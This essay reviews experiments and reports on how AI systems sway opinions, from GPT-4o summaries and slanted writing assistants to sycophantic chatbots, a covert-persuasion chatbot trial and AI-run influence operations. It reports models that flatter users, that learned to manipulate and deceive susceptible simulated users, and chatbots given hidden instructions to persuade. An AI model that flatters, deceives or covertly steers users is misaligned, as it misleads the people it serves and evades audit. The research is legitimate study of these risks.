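A chatbot's answer to a history question may lean one way even when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some people read text from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers either asked GPT-4o for an ordinary summary, in the role of a historian and teacher, or gave it liberal or conservative opinions to write from. All the summaries were factually accurate.

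Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). They averaged 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading the ordinary GPT-4o summary, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The average was 3.67 for the deliberately liberal summary and 3.36 for the deliberately conservative one. So GPT-4o's default slant had about half the effect of an intentional liberal slant.

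An effect of 0.14 standard deviations is in the same range as the effects of the Chinese politics textbooks, but these readers answered straight after reading, whereas some of those students answered years after the course. Karell said in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that finding any effect was a little surprising. The team had deliberately picked little-known events, and Karell thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect. The default summaries also had no statistically significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but this is still weak evidence for a large claim.

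Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard either. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares its language editions and describes how the same events may appear as a heroic defence of independence in Romanian, but as a failed rebellion or a justified annexation in Turkish or Russian. The experiment therefore measures how much two accounts differ, and can't show which is fair. Replacing one human-written encyclopedia with another might change readers' views just as much.

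### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Writing assistants are a stranger case because the person being influenced is also the author. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour one side.

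In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. That is a persuasion rate of about 15%, although it measures questionnaire answers rather than votes. The assistant that criticized social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so they weren't simply accepting whatever it suggested. Few of them noticed the slant. Among people who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

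Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" and point out that a model could favor certain opinions by accident. But they tested a model with a strong, deliberate slant. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions tended to shift to that side, so the researchers inserted another hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to maintain the slant. An ordinary assistant with a mild lean would probably influence people less.

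*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others on 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those given biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, moved less.

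That last group makes the experiment useful for assessing the parity objection, because a list of arguments is much like a leaflet. Writing suggestions seem to influence people more than the same arguments on a page. However, psychologists have long known that producing an argument changes people's opinions more than receiving one. Irving Janis and Bert King (1954) asked students to give a talk in favour of a position, and found that the speakers generally changed their opinions more than the listeners did. A teacher who sets an essay title can use the same effect, but the pupil knows that the teacher chose the title, whereas someone using a writing assistant believes they are choosing what to say.

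Telling people that the assistant was biased didn't reduce its influence on their attitudes. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's views and, weeks later, asked them to write about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons. They warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards. Both groups' attitudes shifted as much as those of participants who weren't told.

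This contrasts with the earlier finding that a short warning nearly halved the effect of chatbots that openly argue. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* likewise found that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they heard it was biased against their party. Perhaps people who argue with a chatbot can discount its claims because they know which ones came from it, while people who write with an assistant feel that the text is their own work. That doesn't explain why the people who rejected every suggestion also shifted, but the assistant may have influenced them by changing which arguments came to mind.

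### The order of search results

Search engines raised many of the same worries a decade ago. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson argued that biased rankings would be "an entirely new type of social influence", partly because a single company controls search in most countries, so a candidate harmed by the bias could do nothing to compensate. Epstein (2023) attached the paper to testimony for the US Senate.

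The two researchers built a mock search engine containing 30 real pages about Australia's 2010 election and gave it to Americans, who knew almost nothing about the candidates. Everyone could open the same pages, and only the order varied. One group saw the pages favouring Julia Gillard first, another saw those favouring Tony Abbott first, and a third saw an order that favoured neither. In the largest of these experiments, with 2,100 people, the researchers disguised the bias by moving a page that favoured the other candidate up to third place. Still, 70% chose Gillard when the ranking favoured her, compared with 54% under the neutral ranking. For Abbott the figures were 67% and 46%. Only about 9% of the people with biased rankings showed any awareness of the bias, and noticing it did not appear to protect them.

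These are large effects, but the figures that made the study famous are larger still and much less reliable. They come from a measure that Epstein and Robertson called "vote manipulation power", which is the percentage increase in support for the favoured candidate, combined across groups shown search results with opposite biases. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that anyone who rigged a real search engine would favour only one candidate. In the first experiment, Gillard's supporters rose from 8 to 22 in the group whose results favoured her, while Abbott's rose only from 23 to 24 in the group whose results favoured him. Together that counts as a 48% increase. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from moderate Republicans, one of many subgroups that the researchers examined.

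During India's 2014 election, Epstein and Robertson also tested 2,150 voters, who knew the candidates well. Zweig calculated that each ranking moved between 2 and 4% of the people who saw it towards the candidate it favoured. This figure is probably a better guide to the effect on a national election, though the experiment had no group that saw a neutral ranking.

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | What participants already knew | Effect |
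|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Robertson, US | Order of the same 30 pages | Almost nothing about the candidates | 16 to 21 points in choice of candidate |
| Epstein and Robertson, India | Order of search results | A good deal about the candidates | 2 to 4 points in choice of candidate |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Slanted suggestions or none | The topic was familiar | 10 points in the share calling social media good, from the favourable assistant |
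| Shu and colleagues | GPT-4o's default summary or Wikipedia's | Probably little about the events | 0.1 points on a five-point scale |

The last column is a poor basis for ranking the technologies, because none of these experiments compared a chatbot with a search engine and their conditions differed. The American search users had to choose between two unfamiliar candidates in a foreign election, so almost any information could sway them. Readers of GPT-4o's summaries answered questions about strikes and school curricula, on which many already had opinions. The researchers also slanted the search rankings on purpose, whereas GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were slanted without any instruction to be.

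Chatbots still arguably take away a step that search engines left to the user. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a search engine returns documents for people to inspect and judge, while a language model gives one fluent answer that hides the differences among its sources. But people often skipped this step with search engines too. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks, cited by Epstein and Robertson, half went to the first two results.

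Search engines and voice assistants gave users single answers before chatbots did. Epstein, Lee and colleagues studied answer boxes at the top of search pages and spoken replies from voice assistants in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots also give single answers to questions that no answer box could handle, such as whether to leave a job. That looks like a difference of degree, although a user who distrusted an answer box could scroll down to other results.

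### The same bias from people and from AI

The experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) are among the most direct tests of whether AI's influence is distinctive. Glickman and Sharot passed the same small bias along two chains, one that included an AI system and one made up only of people.

The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces in each set were more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people called 53% of them sad. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. A different group of 50 people first judged sets on their own and called half of them sad. In the next stage, they judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their minds. By the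 final block of trials, they had learned the classifier's bias and called 61% of sets sad in their first judgements, before seeing its answer for that set.

In the human chain, a second group of people studied the first group's answers and called 55% of new sets sad, hardly more than the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers and developed no detectable bias.

Glickman and Sharot then switched the labels. Some people saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person, and others saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Both groups became somewhat biased, though less than the people who knew they were working with an AI. So the classifier's influence came partly from its answers and partly from what people thought of AI. The label had a particularly strong effect when people disagreed with the answer they saw. They changed their own answer 32%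 of the time when they thought a human's answer came from an AI, and 11% of the time when they knew it came from a human.

This is good evidence that AI can spread a bias that would have died out among people, but it doesn't show that AI differs from an institution. The classifier was more biased than the people it replaced, and more consistent, whereas the human chain used six answers from each of 50 people. A bias is easier to learn from one source that always errs in the same way. A foreman with fixed habits or a newspaper with a strict house style might have taught it just as well. Glickman and Sharot think the AI's consistency helps explain why people learned from it so quickly.

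The researchers also worked out why the classifier exaggerated the bias. When they trained it on accurate labels with a 3% tilt towards sadness, its own bias was 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it called every set of faces sad. If the faces give no clue to the right label, the best strategy is to always guess the more common one. People's answers fell between accurate and random, because they were right only 63% of the time. A language model is a very different system, so the experiment can't show whether political leanings grow in the same way, but human answers are least consistent on contested questions.

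Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for financial managers. After seeing a series of these pictures, people became more likely to pick a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager, with the share rising from 32% to 38%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change. The experiment did not compare the generated pictures with photographs in business magazines, which have presumably had the same effect for decades.

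AI can pass on better judgement too. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate, while those who worked with a biased one became more biased and underestimated its influence on them. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that AI recommendations could strengthen or reverse people's gender stereotypes, depending on which way the researchers had set the recommendations. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a misleading AI kept making its errors on ambiguous cases after the researchers took it away.

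### Flattery

A sycophantic model, which agrees with its users or flatters them, pushes people towards whatever they already think, whereas a slanted model pushes everyone in the same direction. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 11 models for personal advice and found that they endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

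Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a franker one. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic chatbot's users rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The later version in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), adds a third experiment and reports a 49% gap between models and humans.

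The comparison with humans is a stricter test of AI than it sounds, because the human advice came from professional columnists and from the most popular replies on Reddit, written by strangers with no friendship to protect. A friend who hears one side of a quarrel may be as supportive as any chatbot. The live experiment compared two chatbots, so it can't show that flattery from AI changes people more than flattery from a person.

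In politics, the nearest precedent is the partisan outlet that tells its audience what it likes to hear. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2010) found that the slant of American newspapers followed the politics of their potential readers, and that ownership explained far less. Rathje, Ye and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found something similar with chatbots in three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and talking to one made them more extreme and more confident in their views. A one-sided selection of facts caused the shift in views, while PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation. Fox News and CNN also shifted their viewers' opinions largely by choosing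 which facts to cover.

A newspaper can flatter its readers only about what they have in common, so it can't tell one reader that they were right to walk out on their sister. Courtiers flattered people individually, but few people could afford them. A partisan outlet is also known to be partisan, and its audience knows that the other side reads something else. But two people with opposite politics can consult the same chatbot and each conclude that a neutral source has confirmed their view. I know of no mass medium that could do this.

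Even careful people could be misled in this way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer. The chatbot would have been just as encouraging if they had asked whether films are getting shorter. It might reply with a list of real, recent three-hour films. A user who takes the list for a fair sample has good reason to become more confident that films are getting longer, but has learned nothing about whether they are.

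Most of these experiments lasted minutes. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people in total, including one that ran for three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel like harder work. If that holds up, it could matter more than the effect of any one conversation, because friends and relatives are usually the ones who tell people they are wrong.

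Flattery is also an obstacle for an owner who wants to spread a particular view, because a model that agrees with every user doesn't change anyone's mind. GPT-3's tendency to follow the writer interfered with Jakesch and colleagues' instructions. An owner could have a model agree with its users about most things and steer them on a few, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Where a slant comes from

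It is usually harder to tell who chose a language model's slant, or whether anyone did, than to tell who chose a newspaper's. An editor who wants the paper to oppose a tax can say so at the morning meeting.

*IssueBench* (2025) measures the political leanings of what AI models write in response to requests for help with writing. It contains nearly 2.5 million requests, made by combining 3,916 templates from real conversations with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways. A typical request might ask for an essay or a song about AI regulation. These requests are closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire is. Models from different companies had similar leanings, and on a subset of 20 issues all of them were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters in the United States. The test doesn't measure how this writing affects readers.

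Rival companies are unlikely to have agreed on a slant, so the similarity suggests a common cause, most likely that their models train on much of the same text. Wikipedia alone made up about 3% of GPT-3's training mix, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026). Newsrooms are a precedent for this kind of unplanned slant. Surveys have long found many more Democrats than Republicans among American journalists, and no owner had to arrange it. Readers who wanted a different slant could buy a different paper, but switching models helps less if they all lean the same way. By late 2026 the models no longer all leaned the same way, at least when researchers made them choose candidates, because Grok mostly picked Republicans.

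Post-training gives the company more say. The people who rate a model's answers bring their own opinions, and some companies also write down how the model should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under it, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinions. This part of the process most resembles an editor's choice, and the BBC has published editorial guidelines for much the same reasons. Both documents state intentions. Journalists can explain how they applied a guideline to a story, but finding out how a constitution affected a model takes an audit like *IssueBench*.

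xAI made a more openly political choice when it launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, in October 2025. Elon Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he described as politically biased. Grok writes the articles and selects the sources, and readers can only suggest corrections. Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared 1,000 articles that appear in both encyclopedias, with almost 600,000 citations in total. Grokipedia drew a smaller share of its citations from academic work and journalism, and a larger share from user-generated content, think tanks and campaigning organizations.

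That doesn't establish a political slant, because a think tank can be on either side, and the sample consists of heavily edited Wikipedia pages. Other audits that Mehdizadeh and colleagues review come closer. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that Grokipedia had substantially rewritten about two thirds of the entries they compared, and that the rewritten entries on subjects such as religion and history cited news outlets further to the right. Competition may also have done some good, since Leung and Strumpf found that Wikipedia biographies with a counterpart on Grokipedia went on to attract more readers and more human editing.

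Owners of encyclopedias have done worse. After Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, fell from power, subscribers to the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* received new pages to replace the entry on him, including an enlarged article on the Bering Sea. But subscribers had to cut out the old pages themselves, so they knew which entry the editors wanted to remove. Wikipedia's readers can look up every past edit, but people who ask a chatbot about a politician have no earlier edition of the answer to check.

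Training on user approval can produce influence that neither an owner nor an editor wanted. Cheng and colleagues found that people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, so a company that trains on those ratings will tend to get a more flattering model. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win good ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Real people may be harder to read than simulated ones, and companies don't have to train on ratings so directly.

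The closest precedent is the social media feed. Its ranking algorithm learns from clicks and can end up promoting angry posts even if no one at the company wanted that. A feed can only choose among existing posts, while a language model can write whatever earns a high rating. Salespeople on commission also learn which sentences work, but they know what they are doing, and a colleague or customer can ask them about it. If a model has learned to mislead one user in fifty, there is no memo that could be leaked to expose it, and a test that averages over all users could easily miss it.

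## What happens in ordinary use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk or write about an assigned topic. A company that wanted to change its users' minds would have to wait for the topic to come up or force it on them, as Grok did in May 2025 when it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tested waiting, using a chatbot that argued only when the conversation provided an opening.

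### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use a chatbot the team had built. It ran on two commercial models and could search the web, hold spoken conversations, and import people's preferences from the chatbot they already used. Participants spent about four weeks getting used to it through paid tasks such as planning a trip.

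In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot's system prompt now contained a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The chatbot was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. Everyone could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations.

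After eight weeks, people in one of the two comparison groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income. This was the usual kind of persuasion experiment, run with similar people, so the researchers could compare the two methods directly.

They chose basic income because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. American politicians seldom discuss it, it has had supporters in both parties, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it. A non-profit chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

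| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote (points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for that vote (points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Increase in exposure (points) | 51 | 100 |
| Persuasion rate, assuming y0 is 30% | about 3% | 30% |

The hypothetical vote comes from a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, with neutral answers counted as votes against. Calculating a persuasion rate from it requires y0, the share of people who would have taken the chatbot's side anyway, which the table assumes is 30%. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the covert rate is 100 × 0.01/0.51 × 1/0.70, or about 3%. Everyone in the open conversation heard the argument, so that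 rate is 100 × 0.21/1 × 1/0.70, or 30%. A different y0 would change both rates but not their ratio of about eleven to one.

The interval around the estimated 1-point effect includes zero, so covert persuasion may have had no effect on the vote. The top of the interval, 3.7 points, would mean a persuasion rate of about 10%, slightly more than the median for China's politics textbooks. On the more precise three-question measure of attitudes, covert persuasion moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, with an upper limit of 0.14, while the textbooks mostly moved students by 0.1 to 0.2. The experiment therefore rules out a covert effect close to that of the open conversation, but only just rules out one as large as the larger textbook effects.

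### Few openings and brief mentions

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it, and the covert chatbot had trouble with both steps. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the people it was supposed to persuade had still not encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money on the home page, which increased the share who had encountered basic income to 60%. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

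Part of the shortage came from the need to be discreet. The researchers used a second model to check whether each mention of basic income seemed forced, and deleted closing paragraphs that did before the participant saw them. A less scrupulous operator could have kept those paragraphs, but more people would have noticed them.

Acceptance was low even among people who got the message. The estimate for this group, 0.068, is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones. The low acceptance fits the earlier finding that the number of factual claims predicts how persuasive a conversation is, since a passing remark about basic income in an answer about redundancy pay can't contain many facts.

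Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of that survey, the covert chatbot's effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people differ from the others in how they used the chatbot, so the comparison is only suggestive. Having more persuasive conversations doesn't seem to have increased the effect. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

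The chatbot was probably not just bad at arguing. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with it. They used hidden instructions to make the chatbot argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and give the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine.

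This smaller test is arguably more informative about slanted answers than the main one, because it resembles a user asking a chatbot a question and getting a one-sided answer. The hidden slant had about half the effect of open persuasion, so hiding an argument weakens it much less than lacking an opportunity to make it. People in this test raised the subjects because they were paid to, and it remains uncertain how often they would do so on their own.

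### What users noticed

People in the covert group were 0.13 standard deviations more inclined to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 more inclined to call it biased. They were also about 0.11 less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The loss of goodwill was about three times as large as the gain in persuasion. But they trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and used it about as much during the eight weeks, when they were being paid for regular use.

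Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because arguing harder or more often would make the effort easier to detect and could drive users away. In an extreme example, Grok brought up South Africa with people who had asked about something else, which made it hard to miss. The episode is good evidence that one change to a chatbot's instructions can put a subject into millions of people's conversations, but it is no evidence that they believed what they read.

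An owner may accept losing some users, as Fox News accepted a smaller audience in exchange for a stronger slant. Outside checks might be a better safeguard. The researchers point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's answers, so auditors could ask the same questions regularly and look for changes. But their own chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so auditors who posed as a single typical user would have seen only one side.

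The study could overstate or understate how much real companies can influence their users' beliefs. The researchers paid people to use the chatbot and added features that created openings for persuasion, so real companies might be less persuasive, especially on a subject like abortion, where opinions are firmer. But a determined company might be more persuasive. It could train the model to be more persuasive, where the researchers only changed its instructions, or have it draw on biased sources. Its users would also have relied on its chatbot for years and have no reason to expect an experiment, whereas the participants had agreed to a study in which they knew they might see persuasive information.

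We also don't know how long the main effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a planned second survey when the first one found so little.

### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Economic problems accounted for 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work for 4.5%.

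Records from a commercial chatbot look similar. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. In the United States, about 5.75% of them touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, used a stricter definition. It drew on Anthropic's data for April and May 2026 and counted only conversations mainly about politics or public records. These made up about half a percent of the American total, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half produced an explanation, and 3% ended in advice or a recommendation, a much lower share than for other subjects. In eight states that held primaries in May,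 the political share rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later. Eight states is a small sample, but only two of 210 subjects rose more in those states than politics.

These numbers support the view that chatbots have few chances to influence anyone's politics, but they don't rule out substantial influence. According to the same analysis, Facebook's executives used to defend the company by saying that political content made up only about 6% of what people saw in their feeds. Many critics thought a small share of such a large total could still shape elections. Anthropic's broad figure of 5.75% is almost identical, though it measures conversations rather than posts in a feed. An explanation can also be slanted, so the 3% that end in advice are not the only ones that could change someone's mind.

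The political share of conversations also rises around elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The share about elections or voting was about ten times what it had been in September, when the experiment on basic income ended.

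Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters usually know very little about these contests, and in the experiments on biased search rankings, people who knew almost nothing about the candidates were by far the easiest to sway. Requests for help deciding are rare, but they seem to be more common where an answer could make the most difference. The same records for ChatGPT would be useful, since people use Claude most often for work and study and its users may not be typical.

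### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign with its own chatbot has to get voters to use it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what that would cost.

The researchers began with survey experiments on about 10,000 people. In the first, a conversation with a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. For both, the increase was about 13 points at first and about 5 points a month later. The researchers used the 5-point figure for both methods.

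The advertising estimate assumes that a video has 1% of the effect in the real world that it has in a survey, so 5 percentage points becomes 0.05. Political campaigners said that a thousand views cost about $50, or 5 cents each. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter.

To recruit people to talk to the chatbot, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms. The advertisements cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including the cost of running the model. If each conversation has a 5% chance of changing a vote, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, lowered it to $48. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the version published in 2026 gives a range of $48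 to $75.

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would keep all of its effect outside the survey and that advertising would keep 1%. They had asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive. The typical answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. If both methods kept 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and a chatbot between $340 and $530. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favor the chatbot, and their estimate can't establish which method is cheaper.

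The finding that the arguing itself costs very little is more reliable. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the other spending went on getting people to start a conversation. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached every one of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

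### A covert experiment on Reddit

In some places, persuaders don't need to buy attention. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts there that posted replies written by GPT-4o. Linch reports that these accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds.

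The accounts also posted under false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This was a serious breach of research ethics, because people had come to the forum to argue with one another and had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to receive invented accounts of sexual violence. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash.

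The result suggests that laboratory studies don't always exaggerate AI's persuasiveness. When OpenAI had paid raters judge arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. It did better in the live Zurich study, perhaps because of the invented identities. Linch thinks this unfairness makes the Zurich study more realistic, because anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would probably lie too.

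A person can also pretend to be a trauma counsellor, and people have lied about themselves online for as long as there have been forums. GPT-4o made it easier to invent someone with relevant experience for each discussion. The study doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's success came from these invented people and how much from the arguments. It is also a poor guide to how well AI would persuade people who haven't asked anyone to change their mind.

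### Fake journalists and a fake research centre

Governments that run covert propaganda campaigns have a strong incentive to use the best tools available. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian campaign worked mainly in Latin America, where it tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators set up a fake research organization and hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These employees seem to have written much of the published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

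Their widest-reaching success depended on an old method, impersonation. By their own account, they posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done.

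The Iranian operators depended more on AI. They used it to polish long articles and pitch them to editors under seven false names. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles, and one outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got very few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian campaign would have found it much harder a few years ago to produce articles that read as authentic.

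OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This is close to the parity objection. OpenAI has good access to the evidence, but it also has an interest in playing down the harm its product does.

These two campaigns went further than earlier ones. In 2024 OpenAI reported on five operations and rated them on the six-point Breakout Scale. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a 1 means that a campaign stayed within a single community or platform, and a 6 means that it led to a policy response or to something like violence. None of the five scored above 2. Ben Nimmo, who spoke for OpenAI about those operations, said in an article carried by LAist that AI helped with volume and translation but didn't solve the main problem, distribution. The 2026 campaigns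 solved it by reaching the audiences of established outlets, as Soviet and Russian propagandists had done with planted stories long before chatbots.

### The attention bottleneck

Simon reads the evidence as showing that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and that this will limit AI for the foreseeable future, whether it is used to win votes or to help people stop smoking. Tadepalli agrees, and offers the 2026 midterms as evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republican campaigns spent about 90% of that, yet the Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI had produced a late swing towards the bigger spenders, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead.

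That is fairly weak evidence, because so many other things affect an election. Also, nobody should expect an advertisement with a computer-generated picture to work like a conversation. Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of them replied. Of those who did, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

If every reply had led to a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, a 21-point effect on 1.7% of voters would have shifted the whole group by 0.36 points. That is close to the lower estimate of Fox News's effect on the Republican vote in 2000. If we count only the people who stayed for an hour, the shift falls below 0.1 points. Real campaigns would probably shift voters by less than 0.36 points, since people who answer political texts are unlikely to be the easiest to persuade and an opponent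 can send texts too.

On deliberate persuasion by campaigns, the sceptic has the stronger argument. Few people respond to texts and advertisements, which suggests that a chatbot has no special advantage in competing for people's time. This also explains why campaigns that use AI achieve little, even though AI can outperform expert human persuaders in experiments.

### Where attention is not the problem

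People who bring a chatbot their own question are already paying attention, and they are much more likely to get advice on other subjects than on politics. A company with a commercial interest in the answer would have a chance to influence them each time they asked. The experiment on basic income offers little reassurance, because most of the difficulty was in working an unrelated subject into the conversation, and nobody has run an eight-week trial of a chatbot that quietly favours, for example, one kind of mortgage.

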